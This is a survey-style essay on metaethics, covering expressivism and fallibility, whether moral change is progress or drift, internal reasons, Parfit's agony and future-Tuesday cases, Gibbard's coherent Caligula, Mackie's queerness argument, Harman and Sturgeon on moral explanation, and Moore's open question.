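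Ridge thinks Anna's state of mind can be consistent. We can believe that a pen would fall if we let go of it, while admitting that it could fail to. Similarly, Anna can believe that her view would survive every improvement, while admitting that it could not. Gamester (2022) replies in *Fallibility without Facts* that Egan asked instead whether Anna can think that her view could be both stable and mistaken. She needs to be able to think this, but on Ridge's account it is like thinking that the pen could both fall and not fall.

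Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons give a different reply in *Passions and Projections* (2015), a collection of essays on Blackburn's work. They think that someone who says "I ought to do this, but I might be wrong" is endorsing certain ways of revising her attitudes and expressing a belief that revising them in these ways might change her mind. This is close to Blackburn's account, and they think it covers everything ordinary moral thought requires. Realists want to add that a belief could survive all such revisions and still be wrong. Horgan and Timmons treat some of these further claims as metaethical rather than moral, and reject them. Quasi-realists promised to make sense only of ordinary moral talk, not of everything realists say about it.

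But the worry they reject probably isn't limited to philosophers. A woman who has just left Silas's sect might well fear that she is still trapped in some other way, and that no argument she could appreciate would free her. She can fear this without a metaethical theory, because she has seen it happen to her friends.

Horgan and Timmons also observe that people may reasonably keep their own opinion when they disagree with someone equally competent. Gamester replies that even if Anna may keep her opinion, she should be able to think the other person could be right, and the objection was that she can't.

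Bex-Priestley accepts the second of Egan's claims and gives up the third. He thinks each expressivist must believe that their own stable moral judgements are true. Quasi-realists therefore cannot say everything that realists can, but he finds this limit harmless. Anna can still doubt any of her beliefs and think that other people are better judges than she is. She just can't think that her errors are beyond correction, and he considers it healthier not to think that anyway.

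He also describes two ways of giving up the first claim instead. Anna could hope that reflection would eventually lead everyone to the same views, so that even Silas could be corrected. Or she could say that Silas's belief is true relative to his own outlook. Smith and Street hold subjectivist versions of these positions, so Egan's argument does not affect them. On Street's view, Anna and Silas are equally immune from fundamental error, so neither is privileged. The drawback is that Silas, like the consistent torturer, might be making no mistake.

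Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If Silas is less informed and less imaginative than Anna, she has a principled reason to think he is open to errors she is not. But she might meet someone whose outlook is no worse than hers by her own standards, and who would still disagree with her after every improvement. It would be arbitrary to favour her own view just because it is hers. Gamester proposes that in such cases neither view is determinately correct. This treats both people fairly, but it means some moral questions have no answer because reasonable people would never agree about them, and a realist has no reason to accept that.

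Other expressivists question the debate's starting point. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, argues that people who say they might be mistaken are expressing moral uncertainty, though expressivists must then explain what moral uncertainty is. Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), suggests looking at what is wrong with being smug. He imagines clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morality we find horrible, and sees no point in announcing that they are wrong and we are right. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if these beings came to Earth.

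### Measuring one morality against another

People also think that moral views can improve. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis used this to argue for realism in *Mere Christianity* (1952). He argued that anyone who calls one morality better than another is measuring both by a standard distinct from either, and that this standard must be a real right and wrong that does not depend on what people think. He compared this to two people's ideas of New York, where one can be truer than the other only because New York is a real place, whatever either person imagines.

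The conclusion doesn't follow, because a standard can be distinct from two moralities and still depend on somebody's attitudes. We can compare the morality of 1700 with that of 1800 using our own present values, which differ from both. The comparison with New York doesn't help either. One friend's idea of what Nora would like for her birthday can be truer than another's, although the truth depends entirely on Nora's tastes.

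Some moral progress does not require a change of standard. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer counts desirable social changes, as well as better norms and attitudes, as moral progress. A country that starts enforcing an old law against bribery has improved by a standard it already had. C. S. Lewis's argument is about cases where the standard itself changes, as when people who had accepted slavery came to condemn it.

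Our present values are a poor standard for judging those cases, because by that standard they are bound to look better than any earlier values. A later society that had come to admire cruelty could judge by its own values in the same way and call the change progress. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, reports that readers of his blog called it circular to judge the past by today's standards and conclude that today is better.

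Karnofsky answers that by "progress" he means changes that a person has good reason to endorse, not just any changes. The reason might be that they come closer to an objective truth, or that they result from better knowledge and reasoning. His example is the growing acceptance of homosexuality. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices today. An idealising subjectivist can apply the same standard to a whole society, and can add that our present values may fall short of it too.

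### Why the past seems to approach us

There is another reason not to rely on present values. Suppose a society's view of how harshly to punish thieves is a position on a scale, and every decade a coin toss moves it one point up or down. The view is not improving, but if we look back from decade T, how far was the view in decade t from ours?

The difference is the sum of the T − t steps in between, each of which is +1 or −1. When we square the sum, each step multiplied by itself gives 1. Each step multiplied by a different step gives +1 as often as −1, so those products average to zero. The expected squared distance is therefore T − t. If the steps had an average squared size of s², the expected squared distance would be s²(T − t).

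| Decades before the present | Expected squared distance from present values | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a single question, the society might by chance have held our view long ago, abandoned it and later returned to it. But if its views on hundreds of questions drift independently, these chance effects mostly average out, and the total distance between its views and ours shrinks fairly steadily as the present approaches. The past would then look to us like a long movement towards our own values. To people in any other period, it would look like a movement towards theirs, and if they could look ahead, they would see their descendants drifting away from them.

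Moral views don't change at random, but even if they did, past views would seem to move toward ours. We should therefore expect to see this pattern whether or not there has been any progress. This is a problem for subjectivists who measure progress by today's values, because they would find it in any history. It is also a problem for realists who treat the apparent direction of history as evidence that people are discovering moral truths, because they too have to use their present beliefs to decide which changes were discoveries.

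### Telling improvement from drift

We would need signs of moral improvement other than resemblance to our own views. One sign is that people gave up a moral view because they had corrected a factual error. Many defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were by nature unfit for freedom. We can show that this was false without relying on any view about whether slavery is wrong. Sauer mentions scientific findings that discredit supposed differences between groups as one cause of moral progress. If values only drifted, new views would rest on new factual errors about as often as they corrected old ones.

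Realists and subjectivists can both use this test. For a realist, a false belief can hide a moral truth, and for an idealising subjectivist, correcting that belief brings people closer to the attitudes that determine value. But some slaveholders knew what the people they enslaved were capable of, so they had no factual error of this kind to correct.

Removing an inconsistency is also a sign of improvement, though a weaker one. The Declaration of Independence of 1776 stated that all men are created equal, but many of its signers owned slaves. Abolitionists pointed out this inconsistency and called for an end to slavery. In 1848 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun removed the inconsistency by instead rejecting the claim that all men are created equal. To say that the abolitionists' solution was the right one, a subjectivist has to show that informed people would care more about equality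 than about keeping slaves. A realist has to show that the principle the abolitionists kept is true, which consistency alone cannot establish.

The best evidence against drift would be societies arriving at the same values without contact, because drift should drive them apart. If two societies start with the same values and drift independently for t decades, the expected squared distance between them rises from 0 to 2t. The spread of abolition is not a clear example of independent convergence, because Britain used its navy and treaties to suppress the slave trade elsewhere. Even independent convergence would not favour realism over subjectivism, since shared dispositions or similar problems could also explain it.

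Sauer rejects the argument from convergence to moral facts for another reason. He thinks there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have largely agreed about morality, so societies had no initial disagreement to move away from. He may be right about very general values, such as cooperation. But people who agree about cooperation can still disagree about whom they may enslave, and changes in views about questions like that most need explaining.

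Sauer's own explanation of progress does not require mind-independent moral facts. As societies grow, more people share in the benefits of cooperation, and on fairer terms. Some people try new ways of living and show that old restrictions were unnecessary, social movements demand equality, and institutions preserve the gains for the next generation. Sauer concludes that social change is biased towards improvement, though nothing guarantees it.

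If these mechanisms work as Sauer describes, moral change is not random. But a process can have a direction without making anything better. It might favour whatever norms help a society grow rich or win wars. Sauer also needs a standard for judging the results before he can call them progress. He describes reduced discrimination as an example of the moral progress "we want to see". A subjectivist can take that phrase literally and say that reduced discrimination is progress because we would want it on reflection, whereas a realist will say that we want it because it is better.

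## Agony, consistent cruelty and reasons without desires

If a person's own corrected attitudes set the standard, Edwin could cane boys with almost no concern for their pain and still not be mistaken. Critics of subjectivism have looked for cases where this is harder to accept. The best known involve people who think perfectly clearly and still don't care about agony, even their own.

Philosophers usually discuss these cases in terms of reasons for action. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a hammer is about to hit your thumb, the pain it would cause is a reason to move, even if you are looking the other way. *Pain for Objectivists* (Sobel 2005) defines subjectivism about reasons as the view that only a person's contingent concerns ultimately ground that person's reasons. Firth is not a subjectivist of this kind, because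 his ideal observer might disapprove of the caning on grounds that mean nothing to Edwin.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams gave the most influential argument for tying reasons to motives in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He starts with the simple idea that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires, and shows that it needs correcting. A man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixed it with tonic and drank it, his mistake would explain why, but Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink it.

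Williams also has a broad idea of deliberation. By deliberating, people can work out how to fit two aims into one day or what would make an evening entertaining. They can also lose interest in a plan once they imagine it in detail. The motives they start from include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction, and these need not be selfish.

Williams's claim is that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead there from motives the person already has. His main example comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams calls this an external reason statement, because its truth is supposed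 not to depend on Owen's motives, and he argues that such statements are probably never true:

1. If something is a reason for action, somebody could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. An external reason cannot explain Owen's enlisting by itself, since it is supposed to exist even while he has no motive to enlist. He would have to come to believe in it.
3. That belief would bring a new motive with it. But Owen must acquire the motive by deliberating correctly, and not just by giving in to his family's rhetoric.
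4. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If those would lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. If they wouldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

Christine Korsgaard objected that the last step depends on what sound deliberation includes. If deliberating soundly requires caring about certain things whatever else one wants, it could give Owen a new motive. Williams cannot rule this out by saying that reasons must be able to motivate people who deliberate soundly, because we can't apply that test until we know which deliberation is sound. Given his argument, believers in external reasons should still explain what the extra requirements are and why they belong to reasoning.

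Suppose a patient needs medicine, has no false beliefs about it, and would have no interest in getting well however long he deliberated. Williams accepted the uncomfortable consequence of his view that this patient has no reason to take the medicine. He added that we hardly ever know all this about anyone, and that when we insist such a patient has a reason, we may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well.

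### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit describes an imaginary case in which this assumption does not hold. He supposes that he knows a future event will put him in agony. He has deliberated ideally, so he is fully informed, has imagined the agony as well as he can, and has made no error of reasoning. He still has no desire to avoid the agony, and avoiding it would not serve any of his other aims.

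If his reasons depend only on what he wants now, or would want now after ideal deliberation, he has no reason to avoid the agony, even if he could avoid it by pressing a button. Parfit thought this conclusion was obviously false, since the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, and he called the argument decisive. Sobel examines it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) and agrees that we all have such a reason. He also sees that the case is more troubling than cases about morality, because many subjectivists are willing to say that some people have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that some people have no reason to avoid their own agony.

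The agony has to be in the future because Parfit thought that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad in itself. Anyone in agony now therefore has an attitude that a subjectivist could appeal to, but someone whose agony is a month away may have no such attitude yet.

In real life, people who neglect their future pain usually fail to imagine it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but not fore-felt". Subjectivists can correct this failure as they corrected Ruth's ignorance about smoking. But Sobel concedes that someone could imagine the pain accurately and still not care, so he needs another reply.

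Sobel argues first that disliking a sensation is the sort of attitude subjectivists have always had in mind. Parfit had denied that likings and dislikes are desires, partly because we can dislike only what we are feeling now, but can want things to happen next year. Sobel answers that this separates likings from *some* desires, such as the desire to be free of pain, but that both could still be desires of different kinds. He also thinks subjectivists have a good explanation of why likings matter. Subjectivists give authority to attitudes that are accurately informed about their objects, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

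Sobel then needs to show that next month's dislike gives Parfit a reason today. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it later. Next month Parfit will have a reason to escape the agony, because he will hate it. He therefore has a reason to press the button today, whatever he feels about it now.

Parfit thought that subjectivists were not entitled to principles like this, because they can tell people how to deliberate but not what to care about. Sobel replies that the principle does not single out anything as worth caring about. It gives no guidance until a person likes some things and dislikes others. Subjectivists already accept constraints of this sort, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive. If accepting the principle meant that his view was not subjectivism, Sobel would stop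 calling it that, because all reasons would still come from likes and dislikes that nobody had any reason to have.

He suspects that Parfit was really arguing against Williams. If a reason must be able to explain what a person does today, a dislike that begins next month can't provide one. But Railton's theory had already dropped this requirement, since Ruth's adviser could want her to read the leaflet about lung disease even if neither had any motive to read it.

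Sobel's principle also faces two objections. Thomas Nagel suggested that if people must care about their own future concerns whatever they feel now, there may be no good ground for letting them ignore other people's concerns. Sobel answers that a person lasts through time, so his concerns next month are *his* in a way that a stranger's are not. The second objection is about abandoned desires. If future desires count, someone who wanted as a child to drive a fire engine at fifty might seem to have a reason to do it at fifty, long after losing interest. Sobel can reply that only desires for what is happening at the time are an ultimate source of reasons, and at fifty this person has no such desire.

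A harder case is a kind man who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason to start collecting torture equipment now. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion. He could exempt future desires that conflict with a person's present values, but the agony argument would then apply in a new form to someone whose present values are hostile to his future self and who welcomes that self's agony.

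Even if Sobel is right, his reply does not show that agony is bad *because* people are against it. Chris Heathwood argues that the reason comes from having an experience and wanting it at the same time, and that this combined state is good to be in whether or not one wants to be in it. Realist hedonists say much the same about the combination of a sensation and the dislike of it. Sobel thinks Heathwood's view is subjectivism in different words. If two people have the same sensation and only one of them dislikes it, only that person has a reason to avoid it, so the dislike alone appears to provide the reason.

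Cases of pain can't settle this, because both sides agree about when there is a reason to avoid it. They disagree about desires for other things. Sobel thinks that a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream gives a person a reason to choose chocolate, and he calls such reasons "the thin end of the wedge". If informed attitudes have authority over ice cream, it isn't obvious to him why they would lack it elsewhere. Parfit thought that likings give us reasons but desires never do.

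### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In an older example of Parfit's, a man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. Given a choice between mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and great agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody.

If his present desires are consistent and rest on no false belief, a subjectivist who appeals only to those desires has to say that he chose correctly. Parfit (1995) said in an interview that he thought the choice quite irrational, because the agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it will happen on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compared this with the common tendency to care less about a pain because it is further off, even though the delay does not make it hurt any less.

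Michael Smith suggested that subjectivists could criticise the man for drawing an arbitrary distinction, since his desires would be more unified if he treated all days alike. Parfit replied that preferring one pain to another is arbitrary only if nothing about the pains gives us a reason to prefer it. To call this man arbitrary, we have to assume that how much a pain hurts is a reason to care about it and that the day of the week is not. Sobel's principle avoids the problem, since it implies that the man has a reason now to avoid the agony because he will have a reason to escape it on Tuesday.

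Sharon Street takes a bolder approach in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She argues that if we describe such people in enough detail to make them truly consistent, they turn out to be so unlike us that we are no longer confident they are making a mistake. Richard Chappell sets out her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Suppose first that the man's attitude changes at midnight, as in Parfit's version. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. If he foresees this, he will have to stop himself from cancelling, perhaps by locking the doors. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. We may be appalled by what he does on Monday, but perhaps only in the way we are appalled by people who hurt others.

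Street instead imagines a man called Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even when Tuesday comes. He goes through a regular psychological cycle that happens to match the days of the week, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who remains calm while hot coals burn him. It no longer seems crazy for Indy to schedule his operations for Tuesdays, since he will hardly suffer.

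Chappell objects that Indy's indifference to pain is not about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He may just prefer to have pains when they won't make him suffer, which is ordinary. Chappell therefore describes a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts a pain because he believes it falls on a Tuesday.

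| Version | Does he mind pain on a Tuesday? |
|---|---|
| Parfit's original | Yes, as much as on any other day |
| Street's Indy | No, because his experience of pain changes |
| Chappell's version | Yes, if he thinks it is some other day |

Chappell then proposes a test. Indy must choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, the machine would trick him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses it, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, so his case does not show that indifference to it is reasonable.

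The test is fair, and it shows that Street has made a different preference look sensible. She could still insist that a man who chose the first option would be making no mistake, but her description of Indy would not make that easier to believe. Sobel adds that while the machine is running, this man is wrong about the date but not about what the sensation is like. His hatred of it is therefore accurately informed in the way that matters to Sobel. A subjectivist who corrects *all* of a person's false beliefs has more trouble, because if the man knew it was Tuesday, he might not mind.

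### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sobel's principle does not help when the agony is someone else's. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula's chief aim is to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what torture does to his victims, his aims fit together, and he makes no mistake of fact or logic.

Subjectivism about reasons implies that this Caligula has no reason to stop. Critics think this is false because his victims' agony gives anyone a reason to stop causing it. Subjectivism also implies that he has good reason to carry on. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell recommends focusing on this second kind of implication, and gives the example of Bob, who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. Parfit's agony argument seems to count equally against nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all,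 so it is more ambitious than an argument against subjectivism needs to be. Nihilists agree that Caligula has no reason to stop, but they deny that he has a reason to go on.

This version is harder to answer, because someone can doubt that every rational being has a reason to be kind and still be sure that a taste for screams is no reason to cause them. It is also a problem for Sobel's wedge, because Caligula's pleasure in the screams is as well informed as anyone's pleasure in chocolate.

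Some philosophers who derive reasons from agents' standpoints deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. Korsgaard thinks that certain moral judgements are true from every agent's standpoint, and Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily inconsistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, tries to identify which steps in Markovits's argument to resist. The inconsistency is hard to find, because Caligula need not claim any right that he denies to others. He can agree that his victims have every reason to kill him and still protect himself against them.

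Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people, but thinks this sounds worse than it is because we tend to picture an ordinary cruel man. A real tyrant usually wants to be safe and admired as well, and may have friends he would hate to see hurt, so his own concerns give him reasons to restrain himself. Without any such concerns, Caligula is quite unlike anyone we have met. Street adds that Caligula's reasons are not ours, and that we can condemn him without inconsistency and would be right to stop him.

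Caligula's strangeness gives us good reason to distrust our guesses about how he thinks, but less reason to distrust our judgement that he should stop, because that judgement rests on what happens to his victims, who are ordinary people. Street could answer that their agony gives *us* a reason to intervene, and that we wrongly assume it must also give him a reason to stop.

### What it adds to say that he is missing a reason

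Subjectivists and realists can therefore agree that Caligula is cruel and that we should stop him. Williams thought we could sensibly call such a person cruel or selfish, or say that things would be much nicer if he were different. But he suspected that people who also say the person has a reason to change are accusing him of irrationality, and he called that accusation "bluff".

Realists can drop the accusation of irrationality and say that Caligula reasons well from what he cares about but fails to recognise that other people's pain counts against torturing them. This avoids the bluff, but realists still have to explain what he has failed to notice, since he already knows everything about the pain except that it is a reason not to torture.

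In a review of *On What Matters* for the London Review of Books, Gibbard describes Parfit's view that the concept of a reason cannot be defined, only conveyed by examples such as our reason to avoid agony. Suppose that a donation would prevent starvation. Whether you would want to donate after vividly considering the facts is a question about your psychology. We can understand someone who says that there is a reason to donate even if you wouldn't want to, so the claim that there is a reason seems to differ in meaning from the claim that you would want to donate. Parfit reported that Williams seemed not to understand such claims about reasons, and thought Williams might lack a concept that other people have. Gibbard finds almost everything Parfit says convincing, but finds Parfit's final position impossible to believe.

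The example shows that the realist's claim is intelligible, but not that it is true. Michael Smith, who defends a view of reasons based on idealised desires, argues in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that Parfit's arguments against subjectivism fail.

The claim affects what victims can correctly say. A prisoner who begs Caligula to stop is usually telling him that what he is doing to her is a reason to stop, not just trying to influence him as one might try to calm a dangerous dog. If realists are right, what she says is true even though he will never accept it. On Street's view, what she says is false, although everyone who hears what he is doing may have reason to rescue her.

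Blame raises a similar problem. When we blame people, we seem to imply that they had a reason to act differently. Subjectivists must either deny this or say that we can only hate Caligula, fear him and lock him up. Realists can say that he deserves blame because he had a reason to stop. But if no amount of clear thinking could have made him see that reason, blaming him may be unfair.

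## The objection that independent values would be strange and explain nothing

Realists think that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people even though nothing he cares about would lead him to stop. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that no such reasons exist, because they would be too strange. He called this the argument from queerness. In the same year, Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts, unlike the facts of physics, don't seem to explain anything we observe. If both are right, realists believe in facts that would be unlike anything else and for which we have no evidence.

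Harvard University's *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) compares Mackie's argument with the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If phlogiston existed, everything flammable would contain it and release it when burning. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. On the usual reading, Mackie reasons in the same way:

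1. If there were moral values, they would be objectively prescriptive, meaning that they would make demands on people whatever those people wanted.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. Therefore, there are no moral values.

Step 1 is about what people mean by moral words, and step 2 is about what the world contains. Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, accepts step 2 and rejects step 1. He thinks that nothing has absolute authority, but that moral judgements don't presuppose any. He adds that even if people did assume this authority, their moral claims could still be true. Similarly, people once assumed that "down" was the same direction everywhere, but "The cellar is down those stairs" was still true. A subjectivist can say the same about "good". *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that Mackie never meant to abolish right and wrong, only objective values.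 Realists believe in objective values, so they have to reject step 2.

### What would be strange about them

*The Argument from Queerness* explains that Mackie objects to objective values because they would be strange in ways that nothing else in a scientific picture of the world is. Strangeness alone is not an objection, since physics, which Mackie trusted, also includes strange things such as black holes.

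One supposed oddity is that merely knowing about an objective value would move people to pursue it. In Mackie's example, Plato's Form of the Good, anyone acquainted with the Form would seek it because it had "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Knowing the height of a mountain doesn't move people who don't care about mountains.

Realists can deny that values have this power to motivate. A severely depressed man may know that he ought to ring his daughter and feel no inclination to do it. A woman who wrongly believes that she owes a friend money is also as motivated to pay as she would be if she were right, so her motivation seems to come from the belief and not the fact. Expressivists will answer that a state of mind that motivates by itself looks more like a desire than a belief.

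In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sayre-McCord offers pain as a counterexample to Mackie. If a woman says that an experience will hurt but has no motivation to avoid it, we suspect that she is insincere or doesn't understand what she is saying. But pain exists, so a close link between a belief and a motive cannot show that the belief is false. This reply is awkward for admirers of Parfit, because he imagines a man who understands that he will be in agony and doesn't care. They would do better to say that moral knowledge, like this man's knowledge of his future agony, need not motivate anyone.

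Demands that bind people whatever they want are a more serious difficulty. "Go to bed now" is usually advice for people who want to be rested, and we withdraw it if they don't, but "Don't murder children" applies even to someone who wants to murder them. Mackie accepted that some demands are independent of what a person wants. A chess player may not move a rook diagonally, however much he wants to. Mackie even thought it natural to say that a stranger's suffering gives me a reason to help, whether or not I want to. But he thought such demands come from institutions, like chess or promising, that human thoughts and feelings sustain. He rejected only requirements that "simply are there, in the nature of things" (quoted by Joyce in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

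Realists could drop the claim that values have the power to motivate, but they cannot drop the claim that values make demands on people regardless of what those people want. When realists say that torture is wrong whatever anyone feels, they mean that its wrongness counts against torturing people even where every institution permits it. Some subjectivists have a version of the same problem. If they claim that Ruth ought to do what her fully informed adviser recommends, even though she doesn't care at all about advisers, they must also explain how a demand can bind her whatever she wants.

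A further puzzle is how moral features depend on natural ones. If two nurses give the same drug with the same intentions and results, in circumstances alike in every natural respect, one cannot have acted wrongly unless the other did too. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. Moore made a similar claim about intrinsic value but admitted that he did not know what kind of necessity it involved. If a description of what the nurses did doesn't logically entail that they acted wrongly, it is unclear what rules out a world where they did exactly the same thing and acted rightly.

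Many realists answer that mental states depend on physical ones without being logically entailed by them, and that nobody concludes from this that mental states don't exist. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, object that any such dependence needs an explanation. They think that philosophers can explain how the mental depends on the physical, but that realists have no comparable explanation for morality.

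Mackie's last complaint was that we would need a special faculty to detect objective values. Joyce notes that this depends on the rest of the argument, since we would need a strange faculty only if the values themselves were strange. Realists also compare moral knowledge to knowledge of logic. We know that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, although we don't see or hear this truth and have no special organ for detecting it. Knowing that torture for fun is wrong might be similar, although people disagree far more about morality than about elementary logic.

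### The burning cat

Harman's argument in *Ethics and observation* does not depend on values being strange. If you turned a corner and saw some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you would see that this was wrong without having to work it out. Harman asks whether you would be responding to the actual wrongness of the act or only to a moral sense you acquired from your upbringing.

He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Her thought supports her theory because the best explanation of it includes a proton that left the trail. If her training explained the thought equally well without any proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain your thought, we need to assume that the children set fire to a cat, that you saw them, and that you are against cruelty. We don't seem to need also to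 assume that what they did really was wrong.

Harman thinks that all observation depends on some theory, in physics as well as in morality. Nobody could see that a cat was burning without knowing something about cats and fire. He also accepts that a moral principle can explain why burning the cat was wrong. But it doesn't explain why you *thought* it was wrong. Even if the children did it precisely because it was wrong, what moved them was presumably their belief that it was.

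Mathematics seems to be in a similar position, since numbers have no effect on our senses. But physicists use mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations support it indirectly. Harman thinks we never need purely moral assumptions to explain our observations.

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. The average American does not cause us to observe anything either, but facts about the average American consist in observable facts about particular Americans. Moral facts might likewise consist in natural facts that explain what we see. According to Cline's *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (2015), Harman came to hold a view of this kind. The difficulty is that nobody can say how to get from natural facts to moral ones as exactly as we can say how to calculate an average. We have no exact method for colours either, but they still help explain things, as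 when we say that a shirt looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman sees no comparable use for the explanation "She thought it was wrong because it was wrong."

### If Hitler had not been depraved

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often explain things. For example, Hitler had millions of people murdered because he was morally depraved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* (2009) sets out his test: if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have had a very different personality and would not have ordered the murders. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as giving the cat a bath, and you would not have condemned them. So wrongness and depravity pass the test, though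 they could fail it in particular cases. If you disliked children so much that you condemned whatever they did, the wrongness of this act would not help explain your judgement.

Harman may have had a different test in mind. Suppose the children act just as they did and the cat suffers just as much, but what they do isn't wrong. You would still think it was. Sturgeon accepts this, but says the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still see the trail and think, "There goes a proton." He concludes that moral facts do no worse than physical ones on either test.

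The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicist, because she can test her explanation. If protons don't cause vapour trails, something else does, and she can look for it, for example by checking how the trails curve in a magnetic field. No test we could do on the cat or the children would show that the wrongness was absent.

Sturgeon's test also counts some things as explanations when they aren't. If the kettle had not whistled, the tea would not have been hot, but the whistle didn't heat the tea. The boiling water explains both. Similarly, Hitler's racism, paranoia and self-importance made him depraved and also led him to order the murders, so his depravity may not itself explain the murders. Cline reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson makes this sort of point about rudeness. If a man's rude remark offends his host, his words and the way he said them cause the offence.

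According to Sturgeon, this reasoning would also rule out thirst as an explanation. A thirsty woman reaches for a glass because of what is happening in her brain, but we don't conclude that thirst explains nothing. Sometimes the more general explanation tells us more. When heat cracks a glass flask, particular molecules strike the glass, but other molecules would have cracked it if those had not been there. We convey this by saying that the flask cracked because it was at 100 degrees. David Brink argued in 1989 that racial oppression explains the protests in South Africa in the same way. Black South Africans would still have protested if the oppressive laws had been slightly different, and a list of the actual laws would leave that out.

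Leiter (2001) objects that realists need moral facts to figure in the *best* explanation, not just to be relevant. He thinks "Hitler did it because he was depraved" merely redescribes what we wanted to explain. In other cases, people's perception of a moral feature might explain more than the feature does. For example, protesters could be responding to their belief that they are oppressed. But Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, notes that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice, and that when people do perceive an injustice, the injustice may help explain why.

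Cline accepts that oppression causes protest but doubts that this helps Sturgeon. He relies on Pekka Väyrynen's theory that words such as "oppressive" and "kind" suggest an evaluation because speakers generally share the same values, not because the evaluation is part of the words' meaning. A tyrant who thinks oppression is good could then agree that it leads to riots, and the explanation would not mention anything bad. Realists would need explanations that use purely evaluative words, such as "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize", which are much less convincing.

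Sinclair accepts that moral explanations are sometimes good ones but denies that they establish realism. They don't favour realism over subjectivism either. A subjectivist could hold that depravity consists in having traits that we would condemn on reflection. Hitler had those traits, and they led him to order the murders, so the subjectivist can say everything that Sturgeon says about him. The examples therefore help to answer Harman, but they don't show whether depravity is stance-independent.

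### The open question

Realists who want moral facts to explain things are usually naturalists. They take value to be part of nature, and some identify it with a natural property such as pleasantness. In 1903, Moore argued that no such identification could be right. Someone who knows that a holiday was pleasant can sensibly wonder whether it was good, whereas someone who knows that a shape is a triangle but wonders whether it has three sides doesn't understand the word "triangle". Moore thought that the question of whether something is good stays open whatever natural property we know it has, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

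The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from an older argument, which Moore probably took from Sidgwick. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "Pleasant things are good" would mean only that pleasant things are pleasant, so nobody could use the sentence to encourage people to seek pleasure.

Moore's argument threatens subjectivists as well, because approving of something is as much a natural fact as enjoying it. A mother may notice that she approves of her son's ambition and still ask whether his ambition is really good. Moore also considered a subtler definition, on which the good is what we desire to desire, and said that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. David Lewis later defended a theory very similar to the one Moore rejected.

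Harman points out that an argument like Moore's would also show that water is not H2O. People who knew no chemistry could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H2O, even though it was. In the same way, goodness might be pleasantness, or being what we desire to desire, even though nobody could discover this by thinking about what the words mean.

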